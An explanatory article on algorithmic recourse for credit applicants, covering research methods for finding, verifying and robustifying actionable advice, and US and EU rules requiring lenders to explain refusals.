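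Another test used a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data without anyone under 35, to imitate the shortage of young borrowers in real lending records. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under this model and 0.14 under a model trained on everyone, although both models approved the same share of people.

Ustun and colleagues point out that an applicant can follow a correct list of actions exactly and be refused again, because their lists show only the features to change and the applicant may alter another feature along the way. They suggest naming the features that must stay the same, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change.

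### Proving that nothing would work

A lender that uses a neural network can't put the whole model into a small integer program. Kothari and colleagues instead list the profiles a person could reach, then run the model on each one. Exact responsiveness scores are computed in a similar way, but here the list covers every combination of changes open to the person. This list is the *reachable set*, R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}. If the model approves none of the profiles in this set, the prediction is fixed.

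The smallest example has two yes/no features: whether the person has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Neither can change from yes to no. A first-time applicant under 60 could therefore reach all four profiles, but the reachable set of a repeat applicant aged 60 or older contains only their current profile. The most accurate model rejects applicants with that profile, so the 42 borrowers who have it, including the 15 who repaid, cannot change their prediction.

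Some reachable sets are too large to list in full. A partial list is enough to prove that a person has recourse if the model approves any profile on it. If the model approves none, it might still approve a reachable profile that isn't listed, so the method abstains and flags the person for a complete check.

An audit of this kind covers only the people whose records the auditor holds. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* describes ReVer, a method that checks whole groups of possible applicants under a linear model. ReVer looks for *confined* boxes, which are ranges of feature values within which nobody can change their prediction. The statement "somebody in this box has an action that leads to approval" can be written as a list of linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, such a list has no solution exactly when one can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and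 add them to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers prove that nobody in the box has recourse, and ReVer searches for the largest box with such a proof. The lemma applies only to continuous quantities, so whole-number features may require a separate proof for each combination of their values. The paper shows that a single proof is enough for many common constraints.

Possible applicants in the FICO data were divided into 155 groups that shared the same unchangeable features. ReVer showed that every possible applicant had recourse in 54.2% of the groups. An auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have reported this for 91.6% of the groups, and would have been wrong about 37.4% of all groups. The test is strict, because a group fails if even one possible profile lacks recourse, whether or not anyone with that profile ever applies. Still, the result suggests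 that finding recourse for every past applicant is weak evidence that future applicants will have it.

ReVer needs no personal data, only the model and a description of who might be subject to it. The researchers applied it to a published scoring tool that Pennsylvania created for criminal sentencing. The tool adds up points from 37 features, and an offender with fewer than 5 points counts as low risk. The researchers held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including criminal history. They found two groups, one of them men aged 21 to 25, that could never count as low risk whatever their record.

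### When one change causes another

Except where explicit rules link features, such as the one linking account history to age, these methods assume that a person can change one feature without changing the others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows what goes wrong when this assumption is false.

In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The lender approves people for whom salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000. To close the gap with one feature alone, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people put aside 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. The effect of a raise to $85,000 then takes three steps to work out:

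1. Find U from the applicant's present situation: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to 85,000 and keep U as it is.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total instead of $1, so a $10,000 raise has the same effect as the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

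The nearest counterfactual in the paper is the other option, $5,000 more in savings at the same salary. Karimi and colleagues measure each change as a fraction of the feature's range, and by that measure the extra savings are about twice as large a change as the raise. A real applicant might well find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a 13% raise. The equation also leaves out time. The salary rises at once, but the extra $3,000 in savings has to build up, so an applicant who reapplied in the first month would be refused.

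Advice can also fail because it ignores side effects. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicts the yield of a rice paddy, and a counterfactual suggests a higher site with everything else unchanged. But moving 100 metres uphill also makes the paddy about 1°C colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues prove that carrying out the changes in a counterfactual generally leads to the counterfactual profile only if the changed features have no effect on any others. The second part of the convergence claim, that a change in the world has the same effect as the same change inside the model, is therefore false for salary and for most things a person would think of changing first, because changing them also changes other features.

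They instead search for the *causal intervention* that takes the least effort, where an intervention sets one or more features and lets the consequences follow. They prove that this never takes more effort than a successful action copied from a counterfactual, which is true almost by definition because the search includes the copied action among its options. They tested this on four features from the German credit data. One refused applicant, a 32-year-old man, had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. Copying the counterfactual would have meant waiting six years. The best intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months, and it reduced the calculated effort by 42%. Across 50 refused applicants, copying the counterfactual took 39% more effort on average with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. The researchers estimated the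 causal equations themselves, so these reductions in effort are real only if the equations are right.

The causal view also separates features that cannot change from those that people can change only indirectly, which earlier methods treated alike. Applicants cannot set their own credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do, so a method should rule it out as a direct action and still allow it to change. How an action changes a feature also matters. An applicant who borrows from family adds to their savings and can keep saving part of their salary, but a formula that sets savings to a new figure removes the effect of salary on savings.

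### When nobody knows the causes

To recommend an intervention in this way, a lender needs a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others, and an equation for each effect. It must also assume that no unrecorded factor influences several features. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that a lender can't identify the graph or the equations from records of past applicants alone. Methods that ignore causes also assume a graph, one in which no feature affects another.

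Several causal graphs often fit the same data equally well and differ only in the direction of some arrows. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe a mortgage applicant for whom the data don't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt to chosen values takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because the arrow between the two no longer affects the result.

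Li and colleagues propose two ways to choose an action. Worst-case recourse finds the action that takes the least effort among those that succeed under every candidate graph. Graph-weighted recourse gives the graphs weights that add up to 1 and accepts an action if the graphs under which it succeeds have a total weight of at least 1 − ε. For each graph, they estimate the equations with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, and they can require a wider margin of approval where the uncertainty is greater.

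The worst-case rule can leave people with no advice. Suppose an applicant can change only one feature, the lender's model uses only another, and the causal arrow between them might point either way. If it points towards the feature the applicant can change, nothing they do will affect the prediction, so no action satisfies the rule. Researchers tested graph-weighted recourse on 100 people, using 20 candidate graphs built to make agreement difficult. It found an action for all 100 people when the action had to succeed under 60% of the graphs, for 95 at 80%, and for only 38 at 90%.

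Relaxing the worst-case rule can make the advice less reliable. In a simulation with 1,000 refused people, where the researchers knew the true graph, the worst-case rule produced advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. The relaxed rule produced advice for 436, but it worked for only 184. The success rate fell from 74% to 42%, and at least 67 people lost advice that would have worked. A lender that reported only how many applicants received advice would count this as an improvement. A likely reason for the drop is that the relaxed rule lets the search settle for an action that takes less effort but is less reliable, even for people who already had a sound one.

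Even under the worst-case rule, the recommended actions failed for about a quarter of the people who received them. Errors in the estimated equations may be one reason. The researchers supplied the candidate graphs, but a lender would first have to work these out from its own data, which could introduce further mistakes.

### Asking people what they can do

Even a perfect causal model wouldn't show that a particular applicant cares for a parent and can't work longer hours. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people about such limits before computing any advice. Earlier methods mostly showed people recommendations and adjusted them after feedback, so the first suggestions could be impossible to follow.

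Budde and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, the features a person can't change, from soft constraints, which describe how difficult each remaining feature is to change and by how much it can change. For example, someone might easily raise their income, but only by 10%, and be able to raise their savings by 50% with great difficulty. The cost of an action is then a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ × costᵢ, over the features the person can change, where the weight wᵢ is larger for features they find harder to change.

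Few people could write down such weights, so the researchers suggest simpler questions. A person can sort features into those they can and can't change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The method assumes honest answers. Budde and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a false answer only gets a person less suitable advice. But honest people can still misjudge what they will manage, and a questionnaire would not detect that.

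In the experiments on synthetic and real data, hard constraints made it much harder to find actions that changed the decision and led to a realistic profile. Ranking and scoring had a smaller effect, but the resulting advice sometimes relied on the feature a person least wanted to change. Asking people about their limits is still worthwhile, because a method that ignores those limits may report more successes, but some of them will be actions that the person can't take.

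Personal limits also affect judgements of fairness. Ustun and colleagues found that the difficulty of recourse could differ between men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, even when the model didn't use gender. Their calculation gave everyone the same options. When Budde and colleagues added individual constraints, they found further differences between social groups in how difficult the recommended actions were and how realistic the resulting profiles were. An audit that applies the same constraints to everyone could therefore approve a system that gives one group much less usable advice.

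### Comparing the methods

In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) put 27 recourse methods into one testing framework and first tried to reproduce their published results. The original code and data were available for 18. In their logs, the researchers marked every numerical claim as verified for only three methods, APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace. Most of the others are marked as partly verified, a label that covers very different situations. For Leofante and Potyka's method, which is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, 57 of 132 figures came within 15% of the published values, although the method did reliably produce valid counterfactuals. There was no original code for the method of Wachter and colleagues, so the researchers tested it on a small constructed problem, and it passed.

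No method did best overall in the comparison. For each dataset and model, the researchers tested each method on up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions, mostly using the settings from the original papers. Success often depended on the type of model. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the table shows the share of people for whom each method found a profile with the desired prediction.

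| Method | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 74% |
| CFVAE | 100% | 38% |
| LARR | 100% | 0% |
| ProPlace | 100% | 100% |

ProPlace looks like the safe choice here, but it took 38 seconds on the neural network, compared with about half a second for CFVAE. On the larger Adult income dataset, it took almost four minutes.

A method can also have a high success rate and still give useless advice. On the benchmark's Credit dataset, ROAR and RBR, two methods designed to withstand changes in the model, succeeded for everyone but altered all 20 of the model's inputs. Those inputs appear to include sex and age group, which the benchmark classes as unchangeable. The benchmark treats criminal history in the COMPAS data as changeable, so a method could in principle succeed by removing past offences.

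The benchmark doesn't yet support causal graphs and equations, but Ahmed and colleagues plan to add them. For now, a recommendation counts as a success if the model approves the altered profile, even if a person who made those changes would end up with a different one. They also acknowledge that distance is only a stand-in for what people can do, and that judging this will often require studies with the people concerned.

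## Will the advice still hold when the person comes back?

Recourse advice is a forecast of a later decision. An applicant who is told that $30,000 in savings would get a loan approved may need a year to save it, and the advice helps only if the lender would still approve the same profile a year later. By then the lender may have retrained the model or replaced it with another that is just as accurate. People who follow the advice also change the data used to train the next model.

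### Guarding against a retrained model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed choosing each action to withstand the worst model that retraining might plausibly produce. Their method, ROAR, looks for the profile x″ that solves

min over x″, max over δ in Δ: ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″).

Here w stands for the model's current weights, δ for a change in them, and Δ for the set of plausible changes. The loss ℓ grows as the model's output falls further short of approval, c is the effort of getting from x to x″, and λ sets how much that effort counts. ROAR finds the δ that raises the loss most for the current x″, adjusts x″ slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats both steps until x″ settles.

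The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings needs to save $5,000 more to reach the lender's threshold of salary + 5 × savings = $225,000. If retraining could lower the weight on savings from 5 to 4.5, the safe advice is to save an additional $8,333 instead of $5,000. An applicant who follows this advice has to save two thirds more than the additional $5,000, even if the weight never changes.

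Upadhyay and colleagues reported that ROAR did not substantially increase the effort required of people, but later tests were less favourable. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR's recommended changes were up to 30 times as large as those of the paper's own method. With a neural network, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset. Ahmed and colleagues mostly reproduced ROAR's published success rates, but often could not reproduce its figures for effort.

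Part of the effort that ROAR's advice requires comes from its search, which can settle on a poor solution. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the best solution for linear models. The paper limits the total change across all the weights to α, so the worst change falls entirely on one weight. With d features, the algorithm has only 2d altered models to check. The table gives the "price" of the advice, which is the loss plus λ times the effort, under the worst model. Prices are comparable only within a row, because λ and the models differ between rows.

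| Data and model | New method, α = 0.1 | ROAR, α = 0.1 | New method, α = 0.5 | ROAR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Small business loans, logistic regression | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| German credit, neural network | 1.60 | 1.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Small business loans, neural network | 1.12 | 1.90 | 3.17 | 5.73 |

Allowing the model to change five times as much raised the new method's price by 25% for logistic regression on the German data and by 166% for the neural network. The price also depends heavily on which model changes count as plausible. When every weight could move by 0.1 at once, the lowest price from any tested method for the German neural network was about 64 instead of 1.60. The guarantee at the lower price is weaker because it covers fewer possible models.

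A lender can also set α too low. In one test, Kyaw and colleagues trained the later model on more recent small business loans, and ROAR sometimes offered a better balance between effort and success than their own method. They suggest that the later model had changed much more than their α allowed.

The lender often knows something about its next model. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) uses a forecast of that model, such as one reflecting a plan to tighten credit policy. The method minimises β × R + (1 − β) × C, where R is how much worse the advice would do than the safest advice in the worst case, and C is how much worse it would do than the best advice for the forecast if the forecast is right. β ranges from 0, which trusts the forecast completely, to 1, which ignores it.

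### When equally accurate models disagree

Advice can fail even if the lender never collects new data. Several models can be similarly accurate but give the same person different predictions, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. If a lender replaces one such model with another, an applicant may take an action that only the old model would have rewarded.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for one action that every model on a given list would accept. The models can be of different kinds, such as neural networks and decision trees. For models h₁ to hₙ, the problem is

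min over x, max over i: ℓ(hᵢ(x), 1), subject to c(x₀, x) ≤ budget,

where x₀ is the person's present profile and the budget is the most effort they can make. Jabbari's algorithm, ORPM, treats this as a repeated game:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the affordable profile with the lowest weighted loss.
3. Multiply each model's weight by exp(η × its loss on that profile), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
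4. Return to step 2.

Models that still reject the profile gain weight, so later rounds concentrate on them. If the search in step 2 is exact, the result for n models after T rounds is within about 2√(ln n / T) of the best possible, on a loss scale from 0 to 1. In general, this guarantee applies to a random choice among the profiles found. If the losses are convex, it also applies to the average of those profiles, which can serve as a single recommendation. For 24 models and 200 rounds, the bound is about 0.25, which is loose. However, on five of the six datasets, running 1,000 rounds instead of 200 almost never increased the share of people with successful advice.

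Jabbari tested people whom at least half the models had rejected. The table gives success rates on the German credit data with a budget of 2, enough to move one feature by two standard deviations.

| Share of cases in which… | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| an affordable action satisfies a given model, on average | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| every model has an affordable action, possibly a different one each time | 64.4% | 94.5% |
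| one affordable action satisfies every model | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| ORPM finds such an action | 57.1% | 53.4% |

With linear models, many people can't satisfy the strictest model within the budget, even with an action designed for that model. With trees, almost everyone can satisfy each model separately, but the models often require different actions. A larger budget largely solves both problems. At a budget of 5, ORPM succeeded for 99.7% of people with the linear models and 98.4% with the trees.

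The extra burden can be unequal. On the Give Me Some Credit data, people under 40 were less likely than older people to have an action within a budget of 1. The gap averaged 6.7 percentage points for a single tree and was 29.5 points when one action had to satisfy all 12 trees.

An action that satisfies every listed model may still fail on an unlisted one. Jabbari compared ORPM with the method in *ElliCE* (2026), which covers a continuous region of linear models with nearly the same accuracy. On the Give Me Some Credit data, both methods found advice that satisfied all 24 listed models for everyone tested. When Jabbari drew 50 new models from ElliCE's region, none of ORPM's advice satisfied them all, while 99% of ElliCE's did. Drawing models from that region favors ElliCE, and ORPM still did at least as well on four of the six datasets, but satisfying a short list of models is weak protection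 against failing on others.

A returning applicant will face only one model, which the lender chooses. If the lender committed to a model in advance, applicants would not need the extra effort to satisfy every other model it might use.

### Gaming and improvement

Following advice can change a prediction without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. Researchers call this *gaming*, as opposed to *improvement*, which changes the outcome itself. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The applicant looks safer but is no more likely to repay.

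*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to screen software engineers. A master's degree teaches people to program, so it is a cause of being qualified. Frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an effect of being qualified, and applicants can fake it with a script. If many rejected applicants are advised to be more active and run such a script, activity stops indicating skill. A retrained model may then give it no weight, in which case the advice fails because people followed it.

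Accounting for causes when calculating an action doesn't prevent this. Ordinary causal recourse predicts how an action will change a person's features, but it still aims only at the model's approval. König had earlier proposed *improvement-focused causal recourse* (ICR) with other colleagues. Both methods look for the action that takes the least effort, but under different conditions:

- causal recourse: Pr(the model approves the person after action a, given x) ≥ t
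- ICR: Pr(the person is qualified after action a, given x) ≥ t

ICR therefore never recommends faking activity. If the model is accurate, people who become qualified will usually get approved too.

### Which advice survives retraining?

König and colleagues call a recourse method *performatively valid* if the retrained model accepts every profile that the original model accepted, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They assume that retraining produces the best possible predictor, that the approval cutoff stays fixed, and that no unrecorded factor influences more than one variable.

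Under these assumptions, advice stays valid if it changes no effects of the outcome, and if neither the model nor the method that chooses the advice uses those effects. This is a demanding condition because effects are often good predictors. If the model does use them, advice that changes only causes still remains valid in either of two situations:

- The unrecorded influences on the outcome and its effects take new, independent values before the next decision. For example, a psychiatric patient's mood may vary from day to day.
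- Those influences stay the same, and a person's old and new profiles reveal the same information about them. This holds, for example, when each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a personal term.

In a constructed example of what can happen otherwise, half of the applicants have a degree. Their autonomy scores, which are not recorded, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all applicants. Applicants are qualified if they score above 0.45 with a degree or above 0.55 without one. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, but only qualified applicants are active among those without one. The model rejects applicants with no GitHub activity, all of whom lack a degree and score 0.55 or less.

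Suppose they all get degrees. Only those scoring between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, about 18% of the group, compared with 55% of the people who already had degrees. The two groups look the same in the data. If returning applicants supply a fifth of the new data, the qualified share among people with degrees falls to about 43%. A retrained model with a 50% cutoff then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start. A method that estimated each person's own chances, and required them to be at least even, would not have recommended the degree to this group.

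König and colleagues also tested the methods in five simulated settings and one based on college grades. A third of the retraining data came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, acceptance after retraining dropped by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse. ICR's acceptance rates didn't change in any setting. The researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiment shows how badly advice that games the model can fail, but not how often real advice games the model.

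Another approach is to plan for people's responses when fitting the model. Avasarala and colleagues study a linear scoring model with weights w, for which the recommended action is

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w.

C is the cost of changing each feature, G describes how a change in one feature affects others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The method calculates how this action would change everyone's features and true outcomes, refits the model to the result, and repeats until the weights stop changing. Retraining would then give the lender the same model, so the advice would stay valid.

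In one of the two credit experiments, the model's weights never settled when people responded strongly and the method fully refitted the model each time. Smaller updates worked better. The method also requires a known causal graph, and the experiments used simulated responses.

### Can recourse make decisions less accurate?

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, argue that offering recourse can increase errors across a population even when people truly improve. Suppose a lender approves people who are at least 50% likely to repay. If it refuses someone with a 10% chance of repaying, it has a 10% chance of being wrong. The advice that takes the least effort brings this person just to the cutoff, where the lender approves them with a 50% chance of being wrong.

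In what Fokkema and colleagues call the compliant case, the person's chance of repaying really rises to 50%, and the lender approves them with a 50% chance of being wrong. In the defiant case, the person's features change but their chance of repaying stays at 10%, so approving them is wrong 90% of the time.

Their theorem states that the error rate rises in both cases whenever some refused people take up recourse. It assumes that:

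- the model is the most accurate one possible;
- both kinds of error count equally;
- people at the cutoff have a 50% chance of the good outcome;
- recourse takes people exactly to the cutoff.

In a simulated example, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case. The result also holds for models that are only nearly optimal, provided most refused people who take up recourse would have had the bad outcome.

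The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the cutoff. If a lender approved only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and recourse really raised an applicant's chance from 30% to 90%, the chance of error for that applicant would fall from 30% to 10%. Accuracy is also a narrow measure of harm. In the compliant case, more people become able to repay, which is good for them even though their outcomes are harder to predict. The argument is much stronger against gaming, where people default on loans that the lender would otherwise have refused.

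The experiments on real data gave mixed results. On census income data with Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for boosted trees. The researchers had to simulate people's outcomes after recourse with a separate model.

A lender that expects people to use recourse can also raise its cutoff in advance. If it raises the cutoff by as much as applicants can raise their scores, it can approve the same people as before. If applicants only game the model, accuracy stays the same and they waste their effort. If they really improve, accuracy can rise, but some must now improve to get a loan they would previously have received straight away.

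### Training a model so that recourse exists

Some people have no recourse at all, so Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, changed how the model learns. They choose its weights θ to minimise the average of

ℓ(g_θ(x), y) + λ × min over δ in Δ of ℓ(g_θ(x + δ), 1),

where y is the true outcome, g_θ is the model's score and Δ now contains the changes a person could make. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is small when at least one possible change brings the person close to approval.

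The table compares ordinary training with this method. Recourse here means that a standard search found a possible change that would reverse an unfavourable prediction.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new | Recourse, ordinary | Recourse, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
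| German credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 10 percentage points on COMPAS, although Ross and colleagues say that they improved recourse without sacrificing accuracy. Judging from their other figures, the COMPAS model gave about 98% of people a favourable prediction, up from about 73%, so its perfect recourse rate covers only the remaining 2% or so. The result on the Adult dataset is more convincing because recourse more than doubled while the share of favourable predictions stayed at around 30%, though accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

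Ross and colleagues can also lower the approval cutoff to guarantee, with high probability, that at least 95% of people are either approved or have recourse. This doesn't guarantee that people become more likely to repay, because the second term in their formula treats every changed profile as deserving approval. They acknowledge that someone could raise their income, get the loan and still default.

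### Who pays when the advice fails?

If a lender gives advice and then refuses the person who followed it, the applicant loses the time and money they spent. If it approves someone whose ability to repay hasn't improved, that person may default, and both sides lose. Robust advice makes a second refusal less likely, but it requires more effort from applicants, including those for whom the original advice would have worked.

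Upadhyay and colleagues consider it critical that a bank can approve anyone who has fully carried out its advice. A lender could do this by recording each recommendation and the model behind it, then approving returning applicants who qualify under either the old model or the new one. An expiry date would limit how long the lender had to honour each recommendation. The policy would protect applicants from both retraining and a change of model, and would cost the lender little if people who followed the old advice would still repay.

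Honouring bad advice would cost a company more than honouring good advice. In the degree example, the company would have to interview returning applicants of whom only 18% were qualified. A lender that had promised to honour its advice would therefore have a financial reason to recommend only actions that make people more likely to repay. Without that promise, it can retrain its model and leave the applicant with the loss.

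## Do explanation laws require advice a person can act on?

US and EU law both require a lender to explain a refusal. Their explanation rules do not require the lender to tell the applicant how to get approved next time, or to approve an applicant who follows such advice. Explanations can also serve purposes other than advice, and the rules support some of those purposes better.

An explanation can serve the three aims of US lending notices (detecting discrimination, correcting wrong data and obtaining a better decision later). It can also help an applicant contest the decision, which Cheon and colleagues connect with the EU's data protection law. Each purpose calls for different information. The examples in the table come from the lender that approves only applicants under 60 with at least 60,000 in savings.

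| Purpose | Explanation that serves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting discrimination | A score or counterfactual for the protected feature, and an audit of many applicants | A 65-year-old with 70,000 in savings learns that the model would have approved a 50-year-old with the same amount |
| Correcting wrong data | The values on file and their source | A 35-year-old with 62,000 in savings learns that the lender recorded 26,000 |
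| Contesting the decision | The reasons the lender actually applied, and a person who can review them | The 65-year-old shows a loan officer a long record of repaid loans, which the model ignored |
| Obtaining a better decision later | A recommended action, or proof that the prediction is fixed | A 35-year-old with 45,000 learns that another 15,000 would be enough |

The wording of an explanation can also determine whether an applicant spots a mistake. If the lender tells the 35-year-old with the mistyped record to raise their savings to 60,000, the applicant will notice the error, because they already have more than that. If the lender tells them to save another 34,000, they might miss the error and start saving.

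### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A 1976 amendment also entitles people to specific reasons for an *adverse action*, such as a refused loan or a closed account. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

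According to Regulation B's official interpretations, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but the regulation doesn't fix the number. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

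The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) explains how these rules apply to complex algorithms. It quotes a Senate report and court rulings on the purposes of the notices, which are to discourage discrimination, help people correct mistakes, and let them take steps to improve their credit. So recourse is an official aim of the US rules. Yet the official interpretations state that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A letter can say "insufficient savings" without mentioning 60,000, or name a factor without indicating whether it should go up or down.

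The accepted methods for choosing reasons also suit recourse poorly. For scoring systems, the official interpretations describe two methods and allow others that give similar results. Both report the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, taken over either all applicants or only those who just passed. In a linear model with independent features, comparing with all applicants gives the SHAP score, so income can be missing from the list even when a raise would be enough for approval. Comparing with those who just passed is closer to what the applicant wants to know, but it ignores what the applicant can change.

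A lender couldn't fix this by sending a list of responsive features instead. The official interpretations forbid leaving out any principal reason, so if age was one, the letter must include it. Withholding the list from people with fixed predictions, as Cheon and colleagues suggest, would also break the duty to give reasons. These provisions don't prevent a lender from adding a second list, headed "changes that would have led to approval", or a note that there were none.

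### What remains of the federal guidance

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. In a second circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that wasn't the real reason, according to *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary by ICBA, a trade association for community banks.

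The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The agency wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting back its enforcement, but it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026 (*CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). In early December, the CFPB's *Recent updates* page showed no replacement, though it lists mainly press releases and reports. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same message as the 2022 one. No such circular appears on the CFPB pages that list its recent actions, so the number may be a slip for 2022-03.

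The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The main loss for applicants is a federal agency's stated intention to hold lenders with complex models to that duty.

Discrimination law has changed more. The lender's age rule would probably be unlawful in the United States, because Regulation B doesn't let a scoring system count age against anyone aged 62 or over. If the lender's letter to the 65-year-old truthfully gave age as a reason, the lender would come close to admitting discrimination. US courts have recognised that having to explain decisions discourages lenders from discriminating.

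Proxies are harder to expose. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can stand in for protected characteristics, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that lists "rental history" can't show one applicant whether this is happening. Detecting it takes data on many applicants, and such evidence now has less force under the federal rules. CFPB's *Regulations and policy* records that a rule issued in April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it harmed one group much more than others without good reason. The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's law firm summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA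 Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with three other organisations, challenges the rule in court.

An applicant's chance of finding an error depends on where the lender got the data. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows where to look. The applicant has no such lead if the lender itself mistyped a figure. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

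### A ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company may still make them if, for example, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions.

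Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's non-binding preamble. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result.

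The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In October 2019, an Austrian court ordered the company to explain the rating. The company gave her no further information, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the order decided the company had already done enough.

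CK went back to court, where an expert advised that she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the exact ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check that this information was accurate.

The Court of Justice instead held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

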